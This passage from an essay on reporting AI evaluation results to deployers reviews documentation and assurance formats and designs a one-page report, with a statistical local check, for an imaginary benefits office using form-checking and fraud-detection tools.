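Context specification, as Holmes and colleagues describe it, begins with what the deployer needs to know. A team interviews managers, staff and people whom the system will affect, turns their concerns into things that somebody can observe, and records the results in a "Context Brief". The example is an imaginary rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants software to rank job applicants. One concern is that staff may rely on the rankings too much, so the brief lists evidence to collect, such as how often staff override the software, in which direction, and whether anyone records the overrides.

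Those records would come closer to measuring reliance than anything in the formats for developers. But Holmes and colleagues have not yet reported using the process in a real deployment, and they warn that many organisations lack the necessary skills or up-to-date internal documents. A small office might get much of the value from one meeting. If the benefits office manager asked her clerks which forms cause the most trouble, one of them would probably mention the handwritten ones.

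In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process in which an outside assessor interviews everyone from senior leaders to the people the system affects. The assessor then grades each stage of the project, from the first idea to monitoring in use, with separate grades for how the team worked and what resulted. The possible grades are "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" and "industry-leading". In the final report, the assessor gives the whole system one of four overall grades, the lowest of which means the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

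Kim and colleagues tried the process on a private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people at the firm and seven at the agency. At the firm, leaders had pushed for an AI project without consulting the intended users enough, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, a user could find no concrete information on how the model affected people. These findings are useful, and the team could not have learned them from an accuracy figure. But the team collected no performance data on either tool, so it could not compare how much people relied on a tool with how accurate it was.

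| Format | Who prepares it | Tried on deployers? | Reliance measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | developer | no | no |
| Audit Cards | tester | no | no |
| Eval Factsheets | test designer | no | no |
| RiskRAG | software, with the developer | partly, on designers and media professionals | no |
| Evaluation Cards | software, from published results | no | no |
| Context specification | deployer's team | no, only an imaginary example | no |
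| Third-party assurance | outside assessor | yes, at two organisations | no |

### A one-page report for the benefits office

None of these formats would have given the manager everything she needed, because some of the figures have to come from her own office. If her office had rechecked 200 past decisions on each kind of form, and the supplier had tested the fraud check on 400 fraudulent and 400 honest applications, they could have combined their results on a single page like the one below.

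| Is the form complete? | Typed forms (40% of the office's forms) | Handwritten forms (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, in the supplier's test | 882 of 900 right (likely range 97–99%) | 68 of 100 right (58–76%) |
| Clerks without the tool | 170 of 200 right (79–89%) | 180 of 200 right (85–93%) |
| Who should decide | the tool | a clerk, without seeing the tool's answer |

| Other information | |
|---|---|
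| Fraud alarms | In 10,000 applications, expect about 680 alarms. About 190 of them (28%) will be right. Investigate before stopping any payment. About 10 frauds will raise no alarm. |
| What the fraud figures assume | 2% of applications are fraudulent. If the true figure is 1%, only 16% of alarms will be right. If it is 4%, 44% will be. |
| Not tested | Photographs taken with a phone, forms in other languages, and forms issued since the test. |
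| Who did the testing | The supplier's staff tested the tool on forms they chose. A senior clerk rechecked the office's past decisions. Nobody else has repeated either test. |
| When to test again | When the supplier updates the tool, when the office changes its forms or rules, or when many more applications arrive as photographs. |

The 28 per cent figure is uncertain. The supplier's test produced 20 false alarms from 400 honest applications, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3.3 to 7.6 per cent. Even if the tool catches exactly 95 per cent of frauds and the base rate is exactly 2 per cent, the share of alarms that are correct could be from about 20 to 37 per cent. The advice to investigate first would be the same at either end of that range.

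### A local check

The manager can check the figure for handwriting herself. She could draw 100 handwritten forms at random from the past year, run the tool on them, and have a senior colleague decide the correct answer for each without seeing the tool's answer. If the tool gets 68 right, its accuracy on the office's handwriting is probably between 58 and 76 per cent, which is enough to show that it is worse than clerks who get 90 per cent right. At five minutes a form, the colleague would need a little over eight hours.

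When the difference is this large, even a smaller sample is useful. If the tool got 20 of 30 forms right, the range would be about 49 to 81 per cent, still below the clerks' accuracy. If the result were closer, the manager would need to check more forms. For example, if the tool got 86 of 100 right, the range would be about 78 to 91 per cent, and she couldn't tell whether it was better or worse than her clerks. She could leave the decisions to the clerks while she checked more forms.

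For a fair comparison, the tool and the clerks must check similar forms and be scored using the same definition of a correct answer. Lin and colleagues call a written statement of such conditions an "evaluation contract". The clerks' 90 per cent comes from past decisions on other forms, which might have been easier, so it would be safer to have clerks check the same 100 forms as the tool. If they got 90 right and their mistakes were unrelated to the tool's, the difference would be 22 points, with an interval of about 11 to 33.

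This method doesn't work for the fraud check, because 100 applications would contain only about two frauds. The office can instead count how many of its first 100 alarms are right. Missed frauds are much harder to find, since only about one unflagged application in 930 is fraudulent.

### Evidence for each element

| Element | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | experiment | Plain labels helped people read a table of errors. |
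| Results for each kind of form, as counts | statistical argument | The manager needs them to adjust for her case mix and work out the uncertainty. |
| Clerks' accuracy beside the tool's | statistical argument | Whether to follow the tool depends on which of them is right more often. |
| Share of fraud alarms expected to be right | statistical argument | It depends on the office's base rate, which the supplier's test does not reflect. |
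| Conditions not tested | statistical argument | Results for flat scans give no estimate for photographs. |
| Who did the testing | neither | Issuers affect trust in certificates, but no experiment shows that naming the tester improves reliance. |
| When to test again | neither | The interviewing agent's performance changed over time, but nobody has tested whether an expiry notice prompts deployers to check. |
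| Local check | statistical argument | It uses the office's own forms and is large enough to settle the question. |

The experiment on plain wording measured understanding, not reliance. Two other elements have some indirect support. Drug facts boxes helped people choose the better drug, but the trials tested the whole box, so the figures for people who took no drug may not have caused the improvement. Warnings beside difficult cases improved reliance for one kind of bird.

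Researchers could test the whole page by giving it to some offices and the supplier's usual brochure to others. They would need to record which forms each office let the tool decide and how many decisions were right.

### Objections to standard reports

Standard reports can become too long to read. A supplier that completed STREAM, an Eval Factsheet and the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet would answer about 70 questions, many of them irrelevant to a benefits office. The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers already read evaluation reports only at a high level, and several wanted to prioritise different items for different readers. One solution is to put a single page in front of the full record, which anyone can consult to check a detail. The clerks need even less, because they only have to know which forms to decide themselves.

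Testers also need more time and money to produce better reports. Staufer and colleagues concede that the extra work could be hard for small organisations or when deadlines are tight. But the benefits office's supplier could probably add the most useful item, accuracy for each kind of form, in only an hour or two.

In the pilots by Kim and colleagues, outside assessment required interviews of one to two hours with each of 11 people. One expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such an assessment. It makes sense to save outside assessment for systems that could do serious harm.

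Some suppliers object that detailed results would help their competitors. McCaslin and colleagues partly address a related problem, that details of a weapons test could help criminals, by suggesting that developers give sensitive details to an independent body and publish a statement from it. A software supplier could do the same with its test forms. It would have less reason to hide the number of forms or the results for each kind, since the manager could discover the tool's weakness on handwriting within days of using it.

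A thorough report may also reassure people more than it should. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as a sign of a good test, although it shows only how much they documented. Under the Audit Cards scoring system, a report could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the test and explaining why. Evaluation Cards reduce this risk by giving no pass mark or overall grade. The benefits office's page goes further by putting the clerks' results directly below the tool's, so good documentation cannot hide a poor result. The overall grades in third-party assurance are easier to misread, because a clerk could take "adequate compliance with best practices" to mean that the tool reads handwriting well.

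Suppliers could also game a standard report. The supplier might test only neat handwriting, or combine handwritten forms with an easier kind under "scanned documents". McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI companies have tested several variants of a model to score better on particular benchmarks. They also point to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. Even honest suppliers may fill in the form without giving useful answers. Kuehnert and colleagues note that the GovAI Coalition in practice requires a FactSheet from suppliers that want to join, which gives them a reason to complete it but not to make it useful.

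The local check is the best defence, because the supplier can't choose the office's forms or prepare the tool for them. Kuehnert and colleagues likewise recommend using disclosure forms to start a conversation and then adding tests or outside assessment. A single check won't protect the office if the supplier changes the tool, so the manager would need to repeat the check after each update.

General-purpose systems are the hardest to cover in a standard report. If the office buys a chatbot that drafts letters, summarises case files and answers clerks' questions about the rules, there is no fixed set of cases for the report to divide into kinds. One expert interviewed by Kim and colleagues thought that even their broad framework was less suitable for such systems.

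The report could instead have a separate line for each use. For letters, a senior clerk could check 100 drafts and count the serious errors, such as a wrong payment date. Four errors would suggest a true rate of about 2 to 10 per cent, which the manager could compare with the rate in letters that her clerks write themselves. Any use without a line would count as untested. But clerks may soon find new uses, such as translating an applicant's letter, and the office would have to notice and test each one. The office could block all untested uses, but it would then lose much of the flexibility it bought the chatbot for.
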